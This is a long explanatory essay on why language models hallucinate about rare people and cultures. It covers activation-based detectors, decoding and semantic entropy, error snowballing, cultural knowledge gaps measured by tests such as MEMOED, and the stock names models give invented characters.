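If a model's activations show that it doesn't recognise a name, software could use them to warn the reader. Such detectors are commonly measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1. Ferrando and colleagues found a single "unknown" feature with an AUC of 0.73 in a chat version of the original Gemma model. In ordinary text, this feature is active in passages about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. *HalluSAE* (2026) combines 100 features into one detector and links some of them to particular errors, such as substituting one name for another.

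Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. For training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or date in thousands of long answers and label whether the search supported it. They then trained a probe, a simple formula, to predict these labels from the model's activations. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, reached 0.71.

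An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors in practice. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of correct items, the better detector catches 72% of the invented ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented. The detector would flag about 14 of the 20, along with 8 of the 80 correct ones. A reader would have to check 22 items and would still miss 6 inventions. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for high-stakes uses. In a test on short factual questions, they had the model abstain whenever the detector's score was too high. When this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, the model also lost about half of its correct answers.

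The labels also contain errors, so the probes' true performance is somewhat uncertain. When the researchers planted known mistakes in Wikipedia text, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text that another model wrote. This would be surprising if the signal only reflected whether the writer recognised a name. The probe may instead detect whether a name or date fits what the reading model has learned. That could still be a useful warning, but it is different from a model detecting its own ignorance.

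Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something about a subject, not whether the result is true. For example, Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago for many years, so the two names often appear together. If a model gives Chicago as his birthplace, it is relying on that real association, and its activations look much as they do when it answers correctly.

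They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. For each one, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" if it wasn't. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detectors separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.86–0.93, but from associated errors with an AUC of only 0.48–0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

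Part of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated if they depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do, so we would expect associated errors and correct answers to look similar inside the model. But tests that didn't use this sorting method also found similarities, for example in the overall size of the activations for a name. Either way, a detector that relies on recognition will miss errors about subjects the model recognises.

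Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers and 14% of its answers about the most-read subjects, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. A recognition signal should therefore work best for obscure names. A guess based on a surname could be an exception. Gemma's answer about Barnhorst probably depended heavily on his name, so it might count as an associated error even though the model had little or no information about him.

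Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions it had answered wrongly while keeping its correct answers. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. The false attribution of a paper to Karpathy would probably be hard to prevent through training or to detect, because the researcher and the paper are both real and familiar. Obeso and colleagues designed their probes to find invented names and list false connections between real ones as a main limitation.

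## One question asked many times: what decoding adds

Most users can't see a model's activations, but they can test an answer by repeating the question. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, which strongly suggests it had no evidence for any of them. Whether an answer changes like this depends partly on decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text.

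### Prague for everyone, or the wrong town for most

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. When software draws tokens at random instead, two common settings control the draw. Temperature, written *T*, determines how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. Software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as *T* approaches zero the draw approaches greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 90%, and draws only from that group.

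For the invented Bohdan Vrzalík, the model's probabilities were 0.30 for Prague, 0.15 for Brno, 0.10 for Ostrava and 0.009 for each of fifty small towns. Imagine a thousand people like him, with Czech names and no trace in the training text, and suppose that these probabilities correctly describe where they were born. (For simplicity, treat each place name as a single token.)

Greedy decoding places all thousand in Prague and is right about 300 of them. Random drawing at *T* = 1 is right only when the draw happens to match the true birthplace, which has a probability of

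0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 50 × 0.009² ≈ 0.127

It therefore gets about 127 people right. It also places about 300 people in Prague and 450 in small towns, which are the correct totals, but mostly with the wrong people in each place. Other settings fall in between:

| Decoding | Right | Placed in Prague | Placed in a small town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30.0% | 100% | 0% |
| *T* = 0.5 | 24.8% | 71% | 3% |
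| Nucleus, top 50% | 22.3% | 55% | 0% |
| Nucleus, top 90% | 13.9% | 33% | 39% |
| *T* = 1 | 12.7% | 30% | 45% |

No rule for choosing among these places can be right more than 30% of the time. The share of right answers is an average of the places' probabilities, weighted by how often the rule picks each place, so it can't exceed the largest probability. Decoding can reduce errors by making the answers more uniform, but no setting can recover the missing fact about Vrzalík, because it isn't in the probabilities.

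*Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) argues that minimum error is not a useful target for decoding and that developers need to tune decoding settings carefully. That is reasonable for fiction, where greedy decoding would make every Czech character come from Prague. But someone who asks about a real person sees only one answer, so variety across a thousand answers doesn't help them.

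### How one invented detail leads to the next

If the model randomly draws Brno for Vrzalík, it goes on to describe a man from Brno, and Masaryk University, which is in that city, becomes a likely place for him to have studied. The first detail may be random, but the model then favors details that typically go with it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar effect with real names, where mentioning "Lion King" strengthens a model's association with Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen may have developed this way too, since a conviction and a 21-year sentence are plausible continuations once a text describes the murder of two children.

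Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens after a wrong first word. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before working anything out, and then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (It is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685.)

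ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%. Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claims from the justifications and asked about each one in a new chat, such as whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers concluded that the models had made these claims for consistency with their first word, not for lack of knowledge.

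The high error rates partly reflect the design. Every number was prime, and none of the senators or flight connections existed, so a model that tended to answer "no" to the questions about primes and "yes" to the others would get nearly everything wrong. A tendency to answer "no" in the second chat would also look like the model recognizing its errors. Still, GPT-4's results are hard to explain without some tendency towards consistency.

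More randomness didn't help; error rates were still 59% and 82% at a temperature of 0.9. This result counts against a hypothesis in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* that some randomness lets a model contradict its earlier mistakes. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only two models, both now old.

Their questions also had answers that the models could work out. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) looked for the same effect with obscure facts. They gave three chat models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and selected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and built on it. In 92.5% of the answers they could compare, at least one further error followed. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share fell to 48.1%.

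Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong one worked just as well. When asked the question again on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. Sadi and colleagues conclude that the first error came from missing knowledge rather than suppressed knowledge. This fits the Czech example, in which the model commits to Brno without having learned the right town.

Part of the drop may come from their choosing answers that had already gone wrong, since any fresh continuation might well contain fewer errors. Drawing several new continuations from the original wrong fact would show how much this matters. They also repeated the original question, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about the claims that came after the mistake. A model might be unable to give somebody's birthplace correctly and still reject a false detail it added later.

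Other recent experiments confirm that earlier errors make later ones more likely. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 models long tasks with exactly one right output, such as multiplying matrices. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half of the time. To check whether the earlier errors were a cause, they edited answers to the task of replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. Adding errors to the earlier letters made the later letters less accurate, and correcting errors made them more accurate, though the effect was smaller.

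Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was false 74% of the time after a supported claim and 1.08 times as often, or about 80%, after a false one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the rate rose from 29% by a factor of 1.71, to about 50%. The bigger model was therefore more reliable in both situations, although the paper's title suggests the opposite. Its errors were more clustered, but some of the clustering may simply reflect that certain parts of a subject are more obscure than others.

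### Semantic entropy

If a model has no evidence for an answer, its answers should often disagree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues used this idea to define a measure called semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1 and have another language model group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question, so "Brno" and "He was born in the city of Brno" count as one answer. The entropy of the groups measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning.

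Suppose ten answers about Vrzalík name Prague three times, Brno twice, and Ostrava and four small towns once each. The simplest version of the method uses these counts as probabilities:

*H* = 0.3 log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 5 × 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 2.6 bits

If nine of ten answers about Milan Kundera name Brno and one names Prague, the entropy is only about 0.5 bits. A measure that compared wording instead of meaning would give 3.3 bits for both men if all ten answers about each were phrased differently.

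Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording, 0.69 for a classifier trained on the models' activations, and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The results were similar for models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

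They also applied it to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. A model turned each of 150 claims into questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The spread of these answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. This test is closer to the problem of obscure people than the trivia questions are, although the sample is small.

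Sorting answers by meaning can itself cause errors. In one of their examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

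A more serious limitation, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that semantic entropy doesn't detect errors that a model makes consistently. They mean errors learned from false training data, but a strong stereotype has the same effect. Suppose 95% of people with a certain surname were born in one city. A well-calibrated model that has no information about a person except the surname will name that city in all ten answers about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), which gives an entropy of zero. The answer will usually be right, but the errors will all concern people who don't fit the pattern, and the method will give no warning of them.

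Semantic entropy therefore measures how varied the category is, which is only a rough guide to how much the model has learned about the individual. It should flag an invented birthday, because birthdays are spread over the whole year. It would probably miss BERT's claim that the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi spoke Italian, if his name made that answer likely enough.

It also works less well on errors that follow from earlier ones. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that came directly after another false claim than for the first in a series. These later claims were almost four times as numerous as the first ones. Once Brno is in the text, a model may name the same university in every draw.

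For the same reason, repeating a question works better in a new chat than in the old one. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models became more confident after seeing an answer earlier in the conversation, even a wrong one. When seven open models chose wrongly on multiple-choice science questions after seeing mistakes, more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes. Agreement among answers also means little if the chatbot uses a very low temperature, since greedy decoding would repeat the top answer, "Prague", ten times however low its probability was. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and the section on invented terms covers a check that compares only two.

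### Decoding methods meant to improve accuracy

Several methods try to make text more factual by changing how software chooses tokens. Factual-nucleus sampling narrows the nucleus as a sentence goes on and widens it for the next one, on the theory that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. In the table above, narrowing the nucleus for Vrzalík from 90% to 50% raises the share of right answers from 13.9% to 22.3%, but it does so by never naming a small town, although 45% of these people come from one.

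Another approach compares the predictions read from a model's early and late layers and favours tokens that become more probable in the later ones. In principle, this could help when a model has learned a fact but a common pattern competes with it, as may have happened with Sarita Adve's academy. It can't recover a fact that no layer contains.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, provide a useful test of these limits, although they designed their method to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books. It combines a large model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. For each token, the combined probability is

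*p* ∝ *p*(small)^*w* × *p*(large)^(1−*w*)

where the weight *w* depends on how far the user allows the result to depart from the small model. The researchers had the pair write biographies of 183 people, used web searches to check the claims, and divided the people into groups from very rare to very frequent.

As the large model's influence increased, the share of supported claims rose in every group. It rose quickly for frequently mentioned people, but more slowly for rare and very rare people, where it levelled off much lower because the large model was itself unreliable about them. The small model did badly on every group. Mixing the two models could improve the result only up to what the large model had learned about a person.

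Decoding can't create knowledge of a rare person, and this method can also replace knowledge the model has with a guess from the category. Suppose the large model gives a person's true birthplace a probability of 0.60 and Prague 0.20, while the small model, which has never encountered the person, gives the true birthplace 0.01 and Prague 0.50. With equal weights, Prague ends up about four times as probable as the right answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress correct but uncommon facts in this way.

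Chakrabarti's method also uses a stronger model. Where the two models diverge sharply, it lowers the probability of tokens on which their disagreement is far from the average. With the best of several settings, this removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer, depending on the model. The method keeps the average disagreement fixed, which Chakrabarti takes as evidence that the gain doesn't come from closing the knowledge gap between the models. But the stronger model's probabilities still determine which tokens the method favours, so it may transfer some of that model's knowledge.

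*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of abstaining, which the Czech example left out. Another language model scores each claim in an answer from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies the scores. Three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.65, so the answer fails if the threshold is 0.7. The software chooses the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the average error stays below a limit set by the user. It also gives a small probability to abstaining, which always passes. If every answer giving a birthplace for Vrzalík scored below the threshold, the model could only abstain.

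The guarantee applies to the average error rate over questions like those used to set the threshold. If most of these concern well-known people, the error rate on questions about obscure people could still be high. The threshold would also have to compensate for a scoring model that rates Prague as plausible for the same reason the first model did.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which delays the commitment to an answer that caused errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. When they added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. Neither model made any mistakes on the senator questions, which depend on recalled facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise made far fewer errors about pairs of scientists when it reasoned for longer. In both cases the models could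 often supply the relevant facts when asked separately, so reasoning probably helped them combine those facts.

Reasoning before answering seems much less likely to help with a fact the model never learned. One of the three models in Sadi and colleagues' study, Qwen3.6-27B, reasons before it answers. It still produced 21 of the 111 wrong answers, and it got none of those questions right when asked again. But the study didn't run the same model without reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning made invention more or less common.

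Reasoning seems to protect some models from their own earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of a list of numbers and planted errors in the earlier totals. Ordinary models, including large ones, then made more errors of their own, while models trained to reason were unaffected. But the list was in the prompt, so the models could look up each number again, whereas a model asked for Vrzalík's birthplace has nothing to look up.

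An error inside the reasoning is harder to recover from. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large reasoning models were almost perfect at recognizing irrelevant thoughts, yet recovered poorly when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures, the model reconsidered at least once, but only within the wrong line of thought. A guess such as "the name is Czech, so probably Prague" could become a premise in the same way, though this experiment didn't test recall of rare facts.

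Reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. In Amit and colleagues' tasks, it made answers more accurate, but the models' confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUC falling by about 23%. They measured confidence mainly from token probabilities and did not test semantic entropy, so repeated questioning may be less affected.

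## Food and clothing in 110 cultures: how frequent items crowd out rare ones

A language model can lack evidence about a whole culture as well as about a single person. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked in the training text for the causes of what a model writes about different cultures. They used OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, because anyone can search its training documents.

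The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about a neighbour from each of 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat", and similar ones about clothes. They randomly sampled 300 continuations for each culture and topic. Another model then picked out 2,370 different foods and 1,002 articles of clothing from all the continuations.

### Testing whether an item belongs to a culture

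The researchers' test, MEMOED, classifies an item as memorised for a culture if the training text links it to that culture far more than to others. Biryani, a spiced rice dish, passed the test for India. The numbers in the following walk-through are invented.

MEMOED takes every document that mentions both biryani and India, and compares the mentions of India with those of all other cultures:

signal = log₂(mentions of India / mentions of other cultures)

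An article on Indian cooking with 12 mentions of India and 4 of other countries has a signal of 1.6. A document with a signal of zero or more counts as evidence if "biryani" and "India" appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text OLMo-7B processes at once. A restaurant guide with 6 mentions of India and 10 of other countries has a signal of −0.7. A document with a signal between −1 and 0 counts only if the two words are at most two sentences apart. A list of the world's rice dishes with 2 mentions of India and 20 of other countries has a signal of −3.3, which is too low to count.

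The software then divides the number of documents that count by the number of all documents that mention biryani. Say this gives India a score of 0.40. The software does the same for every other culture for which the model produced biryani. Suppose there are 19 of these, and Pakistan scores 0.06 and the rest 0.01 each. India's score is then 4.3 standard deviations above the average of the 20, and Pakistan's only 0.3. The threshold is 2.6, so biryani counts as memorised for India alone. (For items produced for five cultures or fewer, MEMOED simply picks the highest-scoring culture, provided its score is above 1/110.)

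An item that the model produced for six or seven cultures can never pass this threshold, because none of seven numbers can be more than about 2.4 standard deviations above their average. An item that two countries share equally passes only if the model produced it for about 16 cultures or more. The test therefore undercounts shared traditions; biryani, for example, is a common dish in Pakistan too.

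As a check on MEMOED, 257 people born in eight of the cultures and now living in the United States judged which items were typical of their own culture. MEMOED's results matched their judgements fairly well on clothing (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on food (0.67). Some items it labelled as memorised are common in a culture without being emblematic of it, such as business suits in Japan.

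### What the model wrote

The table shows how the answers about an average culture divide into Li and colleagues' four categories.

| Category | Example | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic items, produced for at least 55 cultures | Chicken, jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Items memorised for another culture | A kimono for a South Korean | 11% | 4% |
| Broader descriptions of familiar items | "Grilled chicken", "long top" | 4.9% | 3.1% |
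| Items memorised for the culture in the prompt | Biryani for an Indian | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Of all the different foods, 46% passed the memorisation test for at least one culture, as did 26% of the different articles of clothing. But memorised items made up little of the output. Nearly four fifths of the answers were one of 98 generic foods, which were 4% of the different foods.

Thirteen of the 110 cultures had no memorised food, and 65 had no memorised clothing. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean identical rankings). For a newer version of OLMo-7B, tested on ten cultures, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.59. Memorised foods made up 42% of the answers about Mexicans, almost 30% of those about Indians and none of those about Trinidadians.

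Generic items have an advantage because they are common in all kinds of text. Suppose "jeans" appears a thousand times as often as "ao dai", the name of a Vietnamese tunic. The word "Vietnamese" then has to raise the probability of "ao dai" relative to "jeans" a thousandfold to make the two equally likely. Generic items that were more frequent in OLMo-7B's training text tended to appear in its answers for more cultures. The correlation was 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food, although an appendix reports only 0.36 for food when frequency is measured in documents instead of mentions.

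Li and colleagues also report that almost all generic clothes were at least 1,000 times as frequent as memorised ones. They averaged the ratios to all the memorised items, so a few very rare garments could inflate this figure.

The results fit the hypothesis if we allow for categories within categories. A model with too little evidence about what Yemenis wear can fall back on what people in the region wear, or on what everybody wears. Yemen had no memorised clothing, and about 21% of the answers about Yemenis' clothes named items memorised for other cultures. Most of the rest were generic.

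The results for the United States are harder to explain by frequency. The country is among the cultures that the training text mentions most, yet about 96% of the answers about Americans' clothes were generic and only 3% were memorised. Americans wear generic items such as jeans and T-shirts, so these answers probably don't reflect ignorance. MEMOED can't attribute such items to one culture because they appear in documents about all of them.

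Li and colleagues treat memorised items as desirable and generic ones as uninformative, which makes sense for a question about Vietnamese traditions. But their prompts describe a neighbour, and most people's Vietnamese neighbours are more likely to be wearing jeans than an ao dai. The memorised item can be a stereotype when applied to an individual, so the 91% of generic answers is not an error rate. The same kind of stereotyping occurs when models invent characters from a name or nationality.

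### Clichés, borrowed items and invented customs

A cliché is true of a culture but narrow. Indians do eat biryani, and a model that hardly mentions any other Indian food gives a poor picture of the country without stating anything false. Pakistan had the fourth-highest share of memorised items in answers about clothing but few distinct items, so the model was repeating the same garments. A cliché becomes a hallucination if the model states it as a fact about a particular person without evidence. OLMo-7B's sentences contained the word "probably", so they didn't present clichés as fact.

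A borrowed item belongs to a neighbouring or dominant culture. Describing the kimono as traditional Korean dress is a hallucination, since the Korean equivalent is the hanbok. But the 11% and 4% in the table also include correct answers, such as biryani for Pakistanis and hijabs for Saudis. The hijab counts as borrowed for Saudis because MEMOED credits it to Iran. The documents that mention it with Iran and Saudi Arabia are largely about politics and women's rights, so the test may partly reflect news coverage.

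The model mostly borrowed items from well-documented cultures and gave them to others. The more documents discussed a culture's food or clothing, the more often the model gave that culture's memorised items to other cultures (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). Cultures with less text about their food received more borrowed dishes (−0.52), but clothing showed almost no such relationship (−0.10).

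An invented custom, such as a festival that doesn't exist, is always a hallucination if the model presents it as real. MEMOED contains little evidence about such inventions. About 280 of the foods fit none of its categories, and Li and colleagues say only that such leftovers include hallucinations, typos and brand names. Asking a model to name a dinner also gives it little opportunity to invent. Asking what a wedding ritual means in a little-documented community would be a better test.

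### Larger models and other languages

OLMo-7B is a small model, and the study covered only two topics, in English. MEMOED also counts words that appear near each other regardless of what the sentences mean, so a document explaining that a dish is not Indian would count as evidence that it is Indian.

*What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2-72B and Llama-3.1-70B on the origins of 433 dishes from former Soviet countries. Both had difficulty with dishes from the Caucasus and Central Asia. Their answers were too often Russia when the question was in Russian, and Ukraine when it was in Ukrainian. The researchers also asked several popular chatbots, in Russian, about kyvyrma, a pastry from the Gagauzia region of Moldova. Each gave a different post-Soviet country, and none gave Moldova. A model with little evidence about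 a dish may use the language of the question as a clue to where the dish comes from.

Lavrouk and colleagues then searched a large web collection for documents that mentioned each dish and a country. Accuracy rose with the number of documents that named the right country, but more steeply with their share of all the documents that named any country. The two slopes have different units, so the comparison is only suggestive. If share does matter more, a dish with the right country in 45 of 50 documents might be easier than one with 100 of 500. This resembles the competing associations in Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists. Many of the wrong pairings in Russian and Ukrainian came from faulty extraction of text from web pages, which was not a problem in English.

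Counts can also mislead when a name doubles as an ordinary word. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, had models find the names of Arab and Western places, dishes and people in short texts. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 96% of the Western place names and 81% of the Arab ones, while in English it found nearly all of both. Models did best on Arab names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 mentions in a web collection. They did worse on names with fewer than ten mentions, as expected, but also on names with more than a million. Many of the most frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube", for example, is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped". Most of its mentions may have nothing to do with food, just as most mentions of "Wei Zhang" refer to some other Wei Zhang. However, this experiment tested whether models could recognize names in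 a text, not whether they could recall customs.

Some countries outside the West are well documented. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) found that India was the most common location in the cultural content of two large training datasets. Simply dividing countries into Western and non-Western would not predict either result.

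When a prompt doesn't name a country, language models seem to fall back on the United States. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three models answered questions about social norms in 75 countries. When no country was named, their activations were closest to those for the United States. The further a country was from this default, the more the answers improved when the prompt named it, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. In these cases the models had some of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it until the prompt named the country. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 18 open models' answers about mythology. The answers fell back on a dominant culture although the models contained information about the right one.

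How often a country is mentioned can also be a clue to its size. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, a newer relative of OLMo-7B. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared far more often than the rest. Larger countries tended to be mentioned more, so a model could compare countries' areas fairly well by choosing the more frequent name.

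### Whether the problem is too little text or the wrong authors

A competing explanation is that outsiders wrote much of the text about little-documented cultures. A travel writer in Yemen may describe the daggers and leave out the office clothes. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) makes a related argument that connects image generators to a long history of a "Western gaze". *InsideOut* (2025) uses the term "insider-outsider bias" for a model's tendency to write from the viewpoint of certain cultures by default. If the problem is scarcity, more text should help regardless of who wrote it, but if the problem is that outsiders wrote the text, more of the same kind would only make the clichés more frequent.

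*WAON* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test, using models that match images to captions. It compared 10 million captions from Japanese web pages with 10 million translated into Japanese from English, with the same filtering and the same amount of training. Models trained on the native captions were clearly better at recognising Japanese subjects, so the origin of text matters even when its quantity is fixed. But the native captions also mentioned each of the tested subjects 5 to 12 times as often. Models trained on the translated captions may have done worse because those captions rarely mentioned Japanese things, not because they misrepresented them. In that case the cause would still be scarcity, but a scarcity of Japanese subjects that doesn't show up in the total amount of text.

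Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual model on about 475,000 culture-related examples. Its accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points on social norms and fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge, while its mathematics score fell by 5 points. The examples came from English prompts that the researchers had translated into 66 languages, so if the outsider explanation is right, they should not have helped. But Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, which could also explain the result.

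In a second experiment, Sahu and colleagues kept a whole fine-tuning dataset and added labels such as location and type of cultural content. Training with the labels raised accuracy on social norms by 8 points and lowered it on everyday cultural knowledge by 1, compared with training on the same data without them. The labels apparently helped the model apply what it had learned, but couldn't supply missing facts.

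Several studies use the language of a question as a rough substitute for authorship, on the theory that insiders write mostly in their own language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages. Models are generally better at English, so the researchers subtracted that advantage:

knowledge gap = (local − English, on cultural questions) − (local − English, on neutral questions)

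In Telugu and Nepali, models scored 1.22 lower than in English on neutral questions, on a scale that adjusts for difficulty, but only 0.27 lower on cultural ones. The difference between these two drops, called the knowledge gap, is 0.95 in favour of the local language. The gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. It didn't grow with the amount of text available in a language, but it was larger for models built in the region, which suggests that the choice of training text matters as well as its quantity.

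Translation may have inflated this result. The cultural questions were translated from the local language into English, and the neutral questions from English into the local language. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, both sets of translations increase the knowledge gap. Native speakers removed poor translations, but a good translation can still lose a familiar phrase.

Other comparisons of languages disagree about whether models do worse in English. In *CulturALL* (2026), models scored 36.4% on English translations of cultural tasks, about 8 points lower than on the originals. But in *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models described customs better in English, even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arab cultures. The mythology study may explain the conflict. In that study, the best language for a question was the one with the most writing about the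 myths, whether or not it was the local language. This suggests that the amount of relevant text matters more than who wrote it.

Text in a local language may not be written by people from that culture. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) sorted 30.9 billion web documents by language and, where the web address gave a clue, by country. In 34% of the 5,954 combinations of language and country they analysed, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 combinations, every document came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a "content farm" full of machine translations. This could help explain why *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that models trained on Indian languages were no better aligned with Indian culture than global models, and in some cases were worse than the model they started from.

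People also write stereotypes about their own groups. Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, collected over 2,000 stereotypes from 655 survey responses, mostly by students in India. Some were about the respondents' own groups. For example, Hindus described Hindus as vegetarian, and Jains described Jains as business people. The survey asked for stereotypes that people knew, not ones they believed, but it shows that using text by local writers wouldn't alone keep stereotypes out of the training data.

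Scarcity of text is enough to explain the gaps in models' knowledge of the least-documented groups. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. For better-documented cultures, the source of the text probably matters too. In *MSQA* (2026), results from models developed for French gave some support to the idea that native text improves cultural knowledge, but these models differed from the others in too many ways for a clean comparison. The same study found that ordinary web search did not reliably close gaps in cultural knowledge.

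None of these experiments varies only who wrote the text. To do that, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on accounts by insiders and one on accounts by visitors, with the same customs mentioned the same number of times in both. If the two copies described the culture equally well, who wrote the accounts would matter much less than how often the accounts mention its customs.

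## Characters and experts known only by a name: stereotypes in invented people

In spring 2026 a website called News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. Josh Richman of the EFF listed them in a June post that Techdirt republished. After the EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another article quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director named Jared Cohen.

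Nobody has shown that a language model wrote these articles, and Richman doesn't name a model. But models often give the name "Sarah Chen" to experts they make up. Invented people are a useful test of the hypothesis because a model has no facts to learn about them. Whatever it writes about them must come from a category, such as "digital rights expert", or from habits it acquired in training.

### The same few names

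The blog post *ai names* describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times to name a software developer in a novel. The model answered "Marcus Chen" every time. At least 60 of a hundred spaceship pilots were called Kira, and 80 of a hundred protagonists' wives were called Eleanor.

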